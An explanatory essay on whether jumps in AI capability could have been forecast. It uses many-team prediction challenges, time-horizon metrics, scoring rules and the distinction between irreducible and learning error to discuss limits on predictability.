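# Were AI Capability Jumps Predictable? Estimating Limits on Forecasting with Many-Team Challenges

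## The question and the terms it needs

AI capability forecasting means estimating in advance how well AI systems will perform at some kind of work, or when they will reach a given level of skill. Forecasters have been surprised many times. They may have made poor use of the information they had, or that information may not have been enough for anyone to do much better. A missed forecast alone does not show which explanation is right.

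Social scientists and machine-learning researchers have faced the same ambiguity elsewhere, and have sometimes responded by recruiting many teams to predict the same hidden outcome from the same data. If the teams use many different methods and all do badly, the failure is hard to blame on any one forecaster's lack of skill, and the best score is evidence of how predictable the outcome is. Whether this could work for gains in AI capability depends on what the teams would predict, what they could know, and how their predictions would be scored.

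It can be hard to tell which forecasts missed. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviewed a forecast made that January. It predicted the length of the longest software task that the best AI model could complete about half the time, measured by how long a human engineer needs for the task. That length was about five hours in January, and the forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at roughly 12 hours, and Cotra now guessed that the year would end above 100. The January forecast therefore looked much too conservative ten months before it could be scored, but that judgment rested partly on a shaky measurement, because the task set held few very long tasks and the human times for long tasks were more often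 guesses. Measurement was still a problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Some expected jumps also don't happen. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments that the same measure might reach eight hours by that month. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there had been no very large jump.

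### Designs that use many people

In the common task method, many teams use techniques of their choice to predict the same hidden outcomes from the same data, and the organiser scores them all by the same measure. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, applied it to family life in the Fragile Families Challenge, with 160 teams. They argue that the method makes the result credible whether the predictions are better or worse than expected. A critic cannot attribute good predictions to overfitting (tuning a rule to accidents of the data in hand), because the organiser scores the teams on cases they have never seen, and cannot blame poor predictions on the limits of one researcher or one method. The argument about poor predictions is weaker, since teams with similar training can all overlook the same thing.

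A many-analyst study also gives one dataset to many teams, but it asks them a research question, such as whether a treatment works, and nobody holds a hidden answer to score them against. The aim is to see how much the teams' own choices change the answer. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach back to 1857, when the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to translate an unseen Assyrian inscription independently, to check whether anyone had really deciphered the language. The four versions agreed almost perfectly. In the modern form, the organisers fix the question and the data, and the analysts choose their own methods. Aczel and colleagues recommend that the analysts not discuss their analyses until everyone has handed in a first report. The result is a spread of answers, not an accuracy score,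 so a narrow spread is reassuring only if the analysts have not all made the same mistake.

In a forecasting tournament, people forecast future events, usually as probabilities or percentiles, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The organisers set the wording of each question, the closing date, the rule for deciding what happened and the scoring rule, but they generally do not control what the participants know. One participant may have read every technical report and another only the headlines, so a poor average score can reflect a lack of information as easily as bad judgement. Tournaments have the advantage of concerning the real future, which no participant can have seen, but the results take a long time to arrive.

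### What the forecaster is allowed to know

The information set is everything a forecaster is allowed to know when making a forecast. The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any method could reach for a given outcome and information set. Some error, called irreducible error, usually remains even at the ceiling. Real forecasters add learning error because they use a rule less accurate than the best one. Changing the outcome or the information set can change the ceiling, so it makes little sense to call a gain "unpredictable" without saying what information the forecaster had.

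This qualification matters more in AI than in most fields, because the companies that build the models know a great deal that outsiders do not. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had high-level access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Before publication, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A reader of the published version and a researcher inside Anthropic therefore have different ceilings on the same question. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain even with access to it.

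### Benchmarks, scaling laws and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the score can hardly rise further however much they improve, and on a very hard benchmark several generations of models may all score close to zero. One remedy is to put several benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for mathematics. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance that the model answers correctly is

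P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates all these quantities together from the record of which models answered which questions.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A common form is L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is the compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. E is a floor that extra compute does not lower, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. Researchers can fit such a curve on small models and extend it to forecast the loss of large ones.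 To forecast what a model can do, they also need a relation between loss and performance on tasks.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It is the measure behind the forecast of 24 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it at a 50% success rate and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The procedure starts with skilled people, who attempt a set of tasks while someone times them. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and for each model the researchers fit a logistic curve of roughly this form:

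P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the fitted chance of success is one half.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model can also reliably complete some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic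 scoring, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly in other kinds of work.

### Scoring a forecast

For forecasts of quantities, Salganik and colleagues use holdout R²:

holdout R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the hidden cases. The true outcome of case i is yᵢ, the forecast is ŷᵢ, and ȳ is a simple baseline forecast, which in their study was the average outcome in the data the teams could see. A value of 1 means every forecast was exactly right, 0 means the forecasts had the same squared error as the baseline, and a negative value means they had a larger one. There is no lower limit.

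The choice of baseline matters a great deal for AI, where most measures rise over time. Suppose an index stood at 100, 110, 120 and 130 in four successive years, and then reached 143 and 155. Using the past average of 115 as the baseline gives a squared error of 28² + 40² = 2,384. Extending the line gives forecasts of 140 and 150, with a squared error of 3² + 5² = 34 and a holdout R² of 0.99. That score is nearly perfect, even though the forecast missed the speed-up. If the extended line is the baseline instead, the same forecast scores 0.

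The Brier score is a standard way to score forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that some model will pass a threshold by December scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If 70% was the correct probability given everything in the information set, the forecaster's expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody with the same information can expect a better one. As in the opening puzzle, a score of 0.49 on a single event may come from a forecaster who gave the correct probability.

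Averaging over many events helps only to the extent that they are independent. When a company releases a much stronger model, its scores on dozens of benchmarks tend to go up together. The effective sample size of a set of correlated cases is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For the average of n cases in which every pair has correlation r, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Fifty benchmark gains with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry about as much information as two independent gains.

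### What counts as a jump

A reference trend is a simple extrapolation, chosen before anyone knows the outcome, that serves as a baseline for judging gains and forecasts. A capability jump is a gain on a named measure that exceeds the reference trend by a margin also set in advance.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how someone who sets the trend and the margin after a release can choose the verdict. By Cotra's account, the horizon went from about five hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between releases, a gain of 1.26 doublings. ryan_greenblatt gives a doubling time of around 210 days for the longer history and around 135 days for 2025. Over that interval, the slower trend predicts 0.36 doublings and the faster one 0.56, so the gain exceeded the predictions by 0.9 and 0.7 doublings respectively. With a margin of half a doubling, it was a jump on either trend. With a margin of 0.8, it was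 a jump only on the slower trend, and with a margin of one doubling, it was not a jump on either. The measurement is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and 5.3 hours would have been below even the slower trend.

One way to choose a reference trend is a backtest, which gives a forecasting method only data from before a past date and scores it on what followed. Epoch AI did this repeatedly for four capability measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, scored each on the later data, then added one more observation to the early data and started again. The main score was the error over the following six months. The curves are fitted without the later data, but the people choosing which curves to test can already see it. One of the eight has a separate line for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before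 answering. Few forecasters would have thought to include that line before such models appeared in 2024.

Forecasts also have different targets. Some predict the size of a gain, meaning how far a measure will rise by a given date or from one model to the next. Others predict the date on which a model crosses a threshold, such as a horizon of 24 hours, or a change in the rate of progress. Success with one target does not guarantee success with another, partly because measurement errors affect them differently. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the reanalysis did not test for one possible bias, stronger human testers on the harder tasks. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread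 between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. At seven months per doubling, that would move the date for crossing any threshold by more than eight months but barely change the estimated rate of progress.

Changes in the rate of progress take time to show. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures. In the best-fitting description, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. When the first reasoning model appeared, a one-off rise would have looked the same as a lasting change of pace until later models came out. Even with more data, the estimates still have wide ranges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to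 October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

Whether a gain looks like a jump can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one model's benchmark score rises from 1% to 10% and another's rises from 50% to 59%. The gains are equal in percentage points. But the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise elevenfold for the first model, from 1/99 to 1/9, and by a factor of 1.44 for the second. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, rise by 2.40 and 0.36, so the first gain is more than six times the second on that scale. Neither scale is the true one, though one reason to use log-odds is that ability adds up on that scale in the logistic formula for a single question. A business that wants tasks done may care more about percentage points.

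The time horizon has the same problem, even though hours look like a natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so the longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for an AI than the shorter ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If models' ability grew steadily, their time horizons would seem to jump as they passed through that range and slow down afterwards.

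## What a ceiling on predictability is, and what data can say about it

Suppose a forecaster must predict a number Y from facts X about a case, such as a child's survey answers or an AI model's training compute. Several cases can share the same X but have different values of Y. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls such cases observationally identical. A rule that uses only X has to give them all the same forecast. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the best forecast for the group is its average outcome, m(X) = E[Y | X].

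A real team does not know m(X). It learns some other rule, f(X), from training data, and its error on a new case is

Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)].

The bracket with Y in it is the distance between the case and its group's average. The other is the distance between that average and the team's forecast. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Within a group of observationally identical cases, m(X) − f(X) is the same for everyone, while Y − m(X) averages to zero because m(X) is the group's mean. The product therefore averages to zero, which leaves

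E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²].

The left side is the expected squared error. On the right, the average variance within groups is the irreducible error, and the average squared distance between the forecast and the group mean is the learning error. The cancellation works only if the training data hold no further information about the new case once X is known. In a time series forecast, the earlier points do hold such information about the next one, so they belong in X.

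Lundberg and colleagues use this split to sort out which parts of a prediction task affect which error:

| Part of the task | Affects irreducible error? | Affects learning error? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Yes | Yes |
| The facts in the information set | Yes | Yes |
| The number of training cases | No | Yes |
| The team's method | No | Yes |

"We need more data" can therefore mean two things. Adding cases reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more facts about each case reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because the number of possible combinations of facts grows rapidly. The Fragile Families Challenge had 12,942 facts about each child and only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert could cut the list to 1,000 facts and rule out everything except linear effects and interactions between pairs, there would still be 500,500 coefficients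 to estimate. AI forecasters are in a similar position, since there have been few leading models and many facts could be recorded about each.

### Where irreducible error comes from

To find out why similar children end up with different grades, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families whose data the Challenge used. The teams had tried to predict grades at age 15 from data collected up to age 9, and the best team reached a holdout R² of 0.19. The researchers deliberately picked many children whose grades were far above or below that team's prediction. The main interviewer in each pair did not know the child's grades or the prediction, to avoid steering the conversation towards an explanation.

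They identified three sources of irreducible error. One is events that happen after the data used for prediction are collected. Bella (all the names are pseudonyms) had a settled childhood, but then her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the one term the survey happened to measure, he worked in the basement and often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, when the prediction was 3.15. His grades later recovered.

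Another source is facts that somebody could have recorded in time but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. The survey had no record of this network, and she scored 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04.

The last is coarse measurement. Hennessey was asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and a mother who sometimes threw her out of the house. The data could not distinguish her from children whose relationship with their mother was merely cool. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

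All three have counterparts in AI. A laboratory may invent a training method after forecasts are submitted, keep its internal test results private, or release a model whose training compute outsiders can estimate only to within a factor of several. Better disclosure would help with private results and rough estimates, but the only remedy for events after the forecast is to forecast over a shorter period.

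The interviews are better for suggesting causes than for proving them. The researchers chose children by how far the predictions missed, and a miss combines both kinds of error. To know that the error in predicting Bella's low grades was irreducible, they would need the average grades of other children with exactly her survey answers, and there are probably no such children. Many children also lose a parent without their grades falling. Perhaps the most useful finding is that the researchers found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

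### What a best score shows

Suppose the outcomes in a challenge have a variance of 100, the irreducible error is 60, and the best team's squared error is 75. With the average outcome as the baseline, the predictability ceiling is 1 − 60/100 = 0.40. The best team's score is 1 − 75/100 = 0.25, and its learning error is 75 − 60 = 15.

The organiser sees the 100 and the 75 but not the 60. The error of 75 could also be entirely irreducible, which would put the ceiling at 0.25, or it could be 5 irreducible and 70 learning error, which would put the ceiling at 0.95. The organiser can conclude only that the ceiling is at least 0.25, because the best score is a lower bound on the ceiling. A later team that scored 0.33 would raise that bound, but no number of failed attempts can establish that a score of 0.50 is impossible.

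Even the lower bound can be too high when there are few hidden cases, because the winning score partly reflects luck. If 100 teams all had a true score of 0.25, and chance moved each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner would score about 0.30 on average. Scoring the winner again on fresh cases removes this bias.

When teams all end up near the same score, that is reasonable evidence that they have hit the ceiling if their methods really differed, but it doesn't prove that no method could do better. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) proves how hard it can be to estimate the ceiling from data when outcomes are either yes or no. It considers two hypothetical worlds. In one, the outcome is a coin toss unrelated to any of the features (the recorded facts about each case), so no method can predict it better than chance. In the other,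 a weighted sum of the features determines the outcome exactly, so perfect prediction is possible. Without assumptions about how the features are correlated, no method can tell the two worlds apart more than two times in three while the number of cases stays below some constant multiple of the number of features.

A larger sample does not always help either. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) studies confidence intervals for the probability of a "yes" for a case with given features. If no two cases share the same features, and one assumes nothing about how the probability varies between similar cases, any valid interval has a minimum length that does not shrink as the sample grows. An upper bound on predictability therefore has to come from cases that share the same features or from outside knowledge of how the outcomes arise.

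### Repeated cases and "completeness"

Laboratory experiments often give many people exactly the same task, which makes the variance within a group directly visible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this to judge theories in economics. They estimate the best possible prediction with a method called Table Lookup, which simply predicts, for each set of features, the average outcome of the training cases that share it. They then define

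completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best possible error).

A theory that does no better than the baseline has a completeness of 0%, and one that predicts as well as possible from the same features has a completeness of 100%. In the example above, the best team's completeness would be (100 − 75)/(100 − 60), or 62.5%, even though its R² is 0.25.

One of their datasets has 179 students, each of whom stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The features are the two prizes and the probability of the first one. The errors are mean squared errors on cases held out of the fitting:

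| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table Lookup | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and to treat gains and losses differently, has a large error in absolute terms. Almost all of that error arises because people value the same lottery differently, so a different formula with the same three inputs could hardly reduce it. Better predictions would need new inputs, such as how each person had valued other lotteries. By contrast, the best model of how people make up "random" coin tosses was only 24% complete, so the data the researchers already had still contained much that the model missed.

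The method needs many responses to each lottery. Each lottery had about 160 training responses, so using their average as the prediction adds only about 1/160 of the variance within the group, or roughly 0.4 of an error of 65.58. With one or two responses per lottery, Table Lookup would have predicted badly, and its error would have been a poor estimate of the best possible error. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a machine-learning algorithm used as the benchmark may itself be incomplete by an unknown amount, so, like any best score, it gives only a lower bound.

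A theory can also have high completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness, which is higher for theories that rule out more conceivable patterns. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows, whereas completeness scores only its best-fitting version. Both corrections would matter for AI forecasting, where it is easy to find a curve that passes through a dozen past data points.

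A related approach for yes-or-no outcomes needs a probability for each case instead of repeated cases. If 30% of a group of cases that look the same turn out "yes", the best guess for each is "no", which will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaging these error rates over all cases gives the lowest error any classifier could reach. However, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) explains that the simple version of this method needs the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

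Real capability gains happen only once, so nobody can rerun 2024 many times to see how often reasoning models appear. A developer can train a small model several times from different random starting points, but this measures only the variance due to those starting points.

### Known randomness and simulated worlds

When researchers can't repeat an event, they can sometimes still work out how much its outcome must depend on chance. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) does this for a challenge to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The researchers simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological chance, which determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. Even a model given all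 the non-random facts could reach only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that were predicted. In the challenge itself, the best team using survey data scored 0.76.

Such a bound could be too high or too low. It leaves out every other kind of chance in people's lives, so the true ceiling may well be lower. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, and a medical test might reveal some of them. The ceiling could be higher for a forecaster who has the test results.

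Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, combined a best score on real data with a ceiling from a simulated world. Their question was how many times other users would pass on a link that someone had posted on Twitter. In their model, success S depends on skill, which covers every stable quality of the post and its author, and on luck, which covers everything else. The share of the variance that remains once skill Q is known is

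F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S),

and the highest possible R² is 1 − F. In a world of pure luck F is 1, and in a world of pure skill it is 0. This is the same irreducible error as before, divided by the total variance, for a forecaster who knows skill perfectly.

The real data were 852 million tweets with links from February 2015. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They excluded anything that became known only after a link had started to spread, because predicting that a popular post will stay popular is much easier. Features of the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the author's past average number of retweets raised it to 0.42 for all tweets, and to 0.48 for a smaller set on which every feature was available. Adding more features after that made little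 difference.

Martin and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variance is luck. The plateau makes this plausible, but the argument still rests on a best score, so they also built a simulation. In a network of seven million users, each person who received an item passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. An item's infectiousness was the average number of people each recipient passed it to. For each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, they ran 1,000 cascades, or eight billion in total. The 1,000 cascades for each combination began identically, so any difference between them was due to luck.

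When all items were equally infectious, at a level that gave cascades of a realistic size, the ceiling was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for every item. This is probably because more infectious items produce larger and more erratic cascades, which dominate the variance.

Small errors in prior knowledge had a similar effect. With an infectiousness of 0.3, the ceiling dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate grew from 20% to 30% of the true value. But by the paper's description, all items in this test were equally infectious, and a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the noisy estimates without losing accuracy. The drop seems to apply to a forecaster who does not know how much the items vary, in which case some of it is learning error.

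The paper concludes that realistic limits are not far from the scores its models had already reached. The simulation supports this only loosely. Its ceiling ranges from 0.93 to below 0.6, depending on how much items vary and how well the forecaster knows them, and nobody had measured either on Twitter. The researchers also describe their model of contagion as a dramatic simplification. The finding does seem solid that when success leads to more success, knowing the starting conditions approximately can be much less useful than knowing them exactly.

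### When a ceiling turns out to be wrong

An upper bound calculated from a model can be wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) describes how researchers used phone records to estimate an upper limit on how well anyone could predict a person's next location. The original figure was 93% for most users, and a later refinement put it at 81–85%. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) then reported that recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier steps through a sequence, had beaten the widely used bound. The calculation behind that bound assumed that the influence of past locations fades exponentially. In real movements it fades much more slowly, so the calculation counted some of the pattern as randomness.

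The conventional limit on weather forecasting is about two weeks. It comes from experiments in which researchers run a weather model twice from almost identical starting conditions and see how quickly the runs diverge. Vonich and Hakim (2025) contest this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make its forecasts for dates in 2020 match the weather that followed. The adjustments, which were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, cut the error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained at 33 days.

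This does not mean that anyone could have forecast the weather a month ahead, because the adjusted starting conditions contain information about the outcome, which no forecaster has on the day. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such conditions in real time is an open problem. When they put the same conditions into a different weather model, the improvement was much smaller, peaking at 21%, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Still, the result is some evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable, for a forecaster with better measurements, than the older experiments implied. It does not change the estimate of the ceiling for a forecaster with today's measurements.

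### Can anyone know the final ceiling?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling prediction errors irreducible. They divide the gap between a prediction and the truth into four parts. Three are epistemic, meaning they come from missing knowledge: an approximate model, imperfect measurement of the outcome, and imperfect measurement or choice of the features. The fourth is aleatoric error, the randomness that would remain even with perfect features and a perfect model. Much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible, such as the error from Lola's unrecorded neighbour, is epistemic on this account, since a better survey would have removed it.

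The argument is that only aleatoric error sets a final limit, and researchers can observe it only after removing all epistemic error. They can't tell when they have done that, because nobody knows what data will become collectible or how powerful algorithms will be. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work), which until recently nobody could measure at scale. So researchers can't say how close current predictions are to the limit, and they should speak only tentatively about how predictable things are with current data and technology.

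This seems right as a point about final limits. It means that a low score in any challenge does not prove that something is inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion about the Fragile Families Challenge. The results support the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, but they do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

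But a ceiling can be useful without being final. Yan and Rahal themselves say that statements about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". Once the outcome, the information set and the population of cases are fixed, E[Var(Y | X)] is a definite number, even if nobody knows it. New data bring a new ceiling but don't change the one for the old information set, and new methods only reduce learning error. Whether forecasters in 2023 could have predicted a particular gain depends on the ceiling for what they could have known then, which data from 2025 don't change.

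The part of the objection about new methods is stronger, because it concerns how anyone would estimate the ceiling. A ceiling for a fixed set of information is useful in practice only if the best scores eventually stop rising while the information stays the same. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) offers a test of this on the survey behind the Challenge. For the outcomes that both studies predicted, its models did about as well as the Challenge winners, whose results had appeared six years earlier. Across hundreds of outcomes, the median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of them the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. We would expect the lack of improvement over the winners if they were already close to the ceiling, but also if both studies' models had trouble learning from a few thousand families.

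In the mobility case, by contrast, a new method beat a published limit. This refuted the estimate, which rested on a false assumption, but not the idea that a given set of location records has a ceiling. A claim about a ceiling should therefore come with its evidence, either the best score so far, which can only rise, or an upper bound and the assumptions it depends on.

For AI, specifying the information set is not enough to define the ceiling, because the variance of Y given X also depends on the population of cases. That population is clear enough for children born in large American cities around 2000, but not for capability gains. Models released in 2020 and 2026 were developed with different methods, budgets and degrees of automation, and Yan and Rahal's framework assumes no such shift. If one researcher counted every leading model since 2019 as a comparable case and another counted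 only those since the first reasoning models, they would estimate different ceilings from the same information about the same release.

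## Prediction challenges with hidden outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge drew on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents soon after the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Over time they also interviewed teachers and the children, and added tests and observations at home. Researchers had published more than 750 journal articles from these data. In 2017 the age-15 data existed but nobody outside the study had access to them, which allowed Salganik and colleagues to set up a contest.

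Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half of the families as training data and divided the other half into a leaderboard set and a holdout set. During the five-month contest, teams could upload predictions and see their scores on the leaderboard set. Because teams could tune their models to the leaderboard through repeated uploads, the organisers based the final scores on the holdout set. Nobody knew any team's accuracy on that set until the contest ended.

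The best holdout R² among the 160 teams was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the winner's typical error was only about 10% lower than the error from predicting the average grade for every child, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90. The winning scores somewhat overstate accuracy because they partly reflect luck, although the organisers estimate that this effect was small.

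The organisers also ran a simple regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others.

The task was easier than a real forecast because the teams saw age-15 outcomes for half of the families. From these they could learn how circumstances at 9 were related to outcomes at 15 in those particular years. If evictions had become more common everywhere in the meantime, the teams would have seen it in the training data, while someone making a forecast when the children were 9 would have had to guess. The challenge therefore measured how well teams could predict differences between families in a period they already had data on, and the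 scores were still low. The equivalent for AI would be to predict the results of half of next year's models after seeing the results of the other half.

### What agreement between teams shows

The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were very similar. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining submissions hardly improved accuracy. All the teams predicted most of the children well and missed the same few, so the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the technique.

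A limit on predictability would produce this pattern, but other causes can too. If every team had found the best possible rule, their predictions would be identical and all the remaining error would be irreducible.

One reason different methods make similar errors is that their predictions are cautious. When a method finds little usable signal, whether because the signal is absent or because it is hard to learn, it can keep its squared error down by predicting something close to the average for everyone. Such predictions resemble each other, and they all miss the cases that are far from the average. Salganik and colleagues found that the hardest children to predict were those with unusually high or low grades. For evictions, job losses and training, the large errors were for the families where the event had happened.

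Another is that the teams make the same mistakes. Suppose each of K teams has a learning error of v, and a share ρ of it is common to all of them. If they average their predictions, the learning error of the average is

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Adding teams shrinks the part they do not share, but the common part, ρv, remains however many take part. The mean squared distance between two teams' predictions is 2v(1 − ρ), which also depends only on the part they do not share. Here are two imaginary challenges, each with an outcome variance of 100:

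| | Challenge A | Challenge B |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 60 | 72 |
| Learning error common to all teams | 12 | 0 |
| Learning error particular to each team | 3 | 3 |
| Each team's squared error | 75 | 75 |
| Mean squared distance between two teams | 6 | 6 |
| Squared error of the average of ten teams | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Predictability ceiling (R²) | 0.40 | 0.28 |

An organiser sees only the team errors, the distances and the error of the average, which are the same in both cases even though the ceilings are quite different. So when teams agree and averaging helps little, that is good evidence that individual teams' mistakes are not the main source of error, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all the teams make, or even count as evidence against them. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge shared a lot, including the variables, the training families and much of the available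 machine-learning software.

### Births in the Netherlands

In PreFer, a Dutch challenge on predicting births, Sivak and colleagues could simulate how far chance in conception and pregnancy limits prediction, a check that the Fragile Families Challenge lacked. In *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), the organisers had presented the challenge as a way to measure predictability. It used a survey and government registers. The survey had more than 30,000 variables, including whether people intended to have children, but the outcome was available for only 1,382 people. The registers covered almost six million people aged 18 to 45, with some records going back to the mid-1990s. They included income, work, housing and family ties, but not people's wishes or intentions.

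Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, count over 150 participants and over 70 models. The teams used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child in 2021–2023. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, they could train on the outcomes of other people in the same years. These are the F1 scores:

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
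| Stated intentions alone | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated limit from reproductive chance | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

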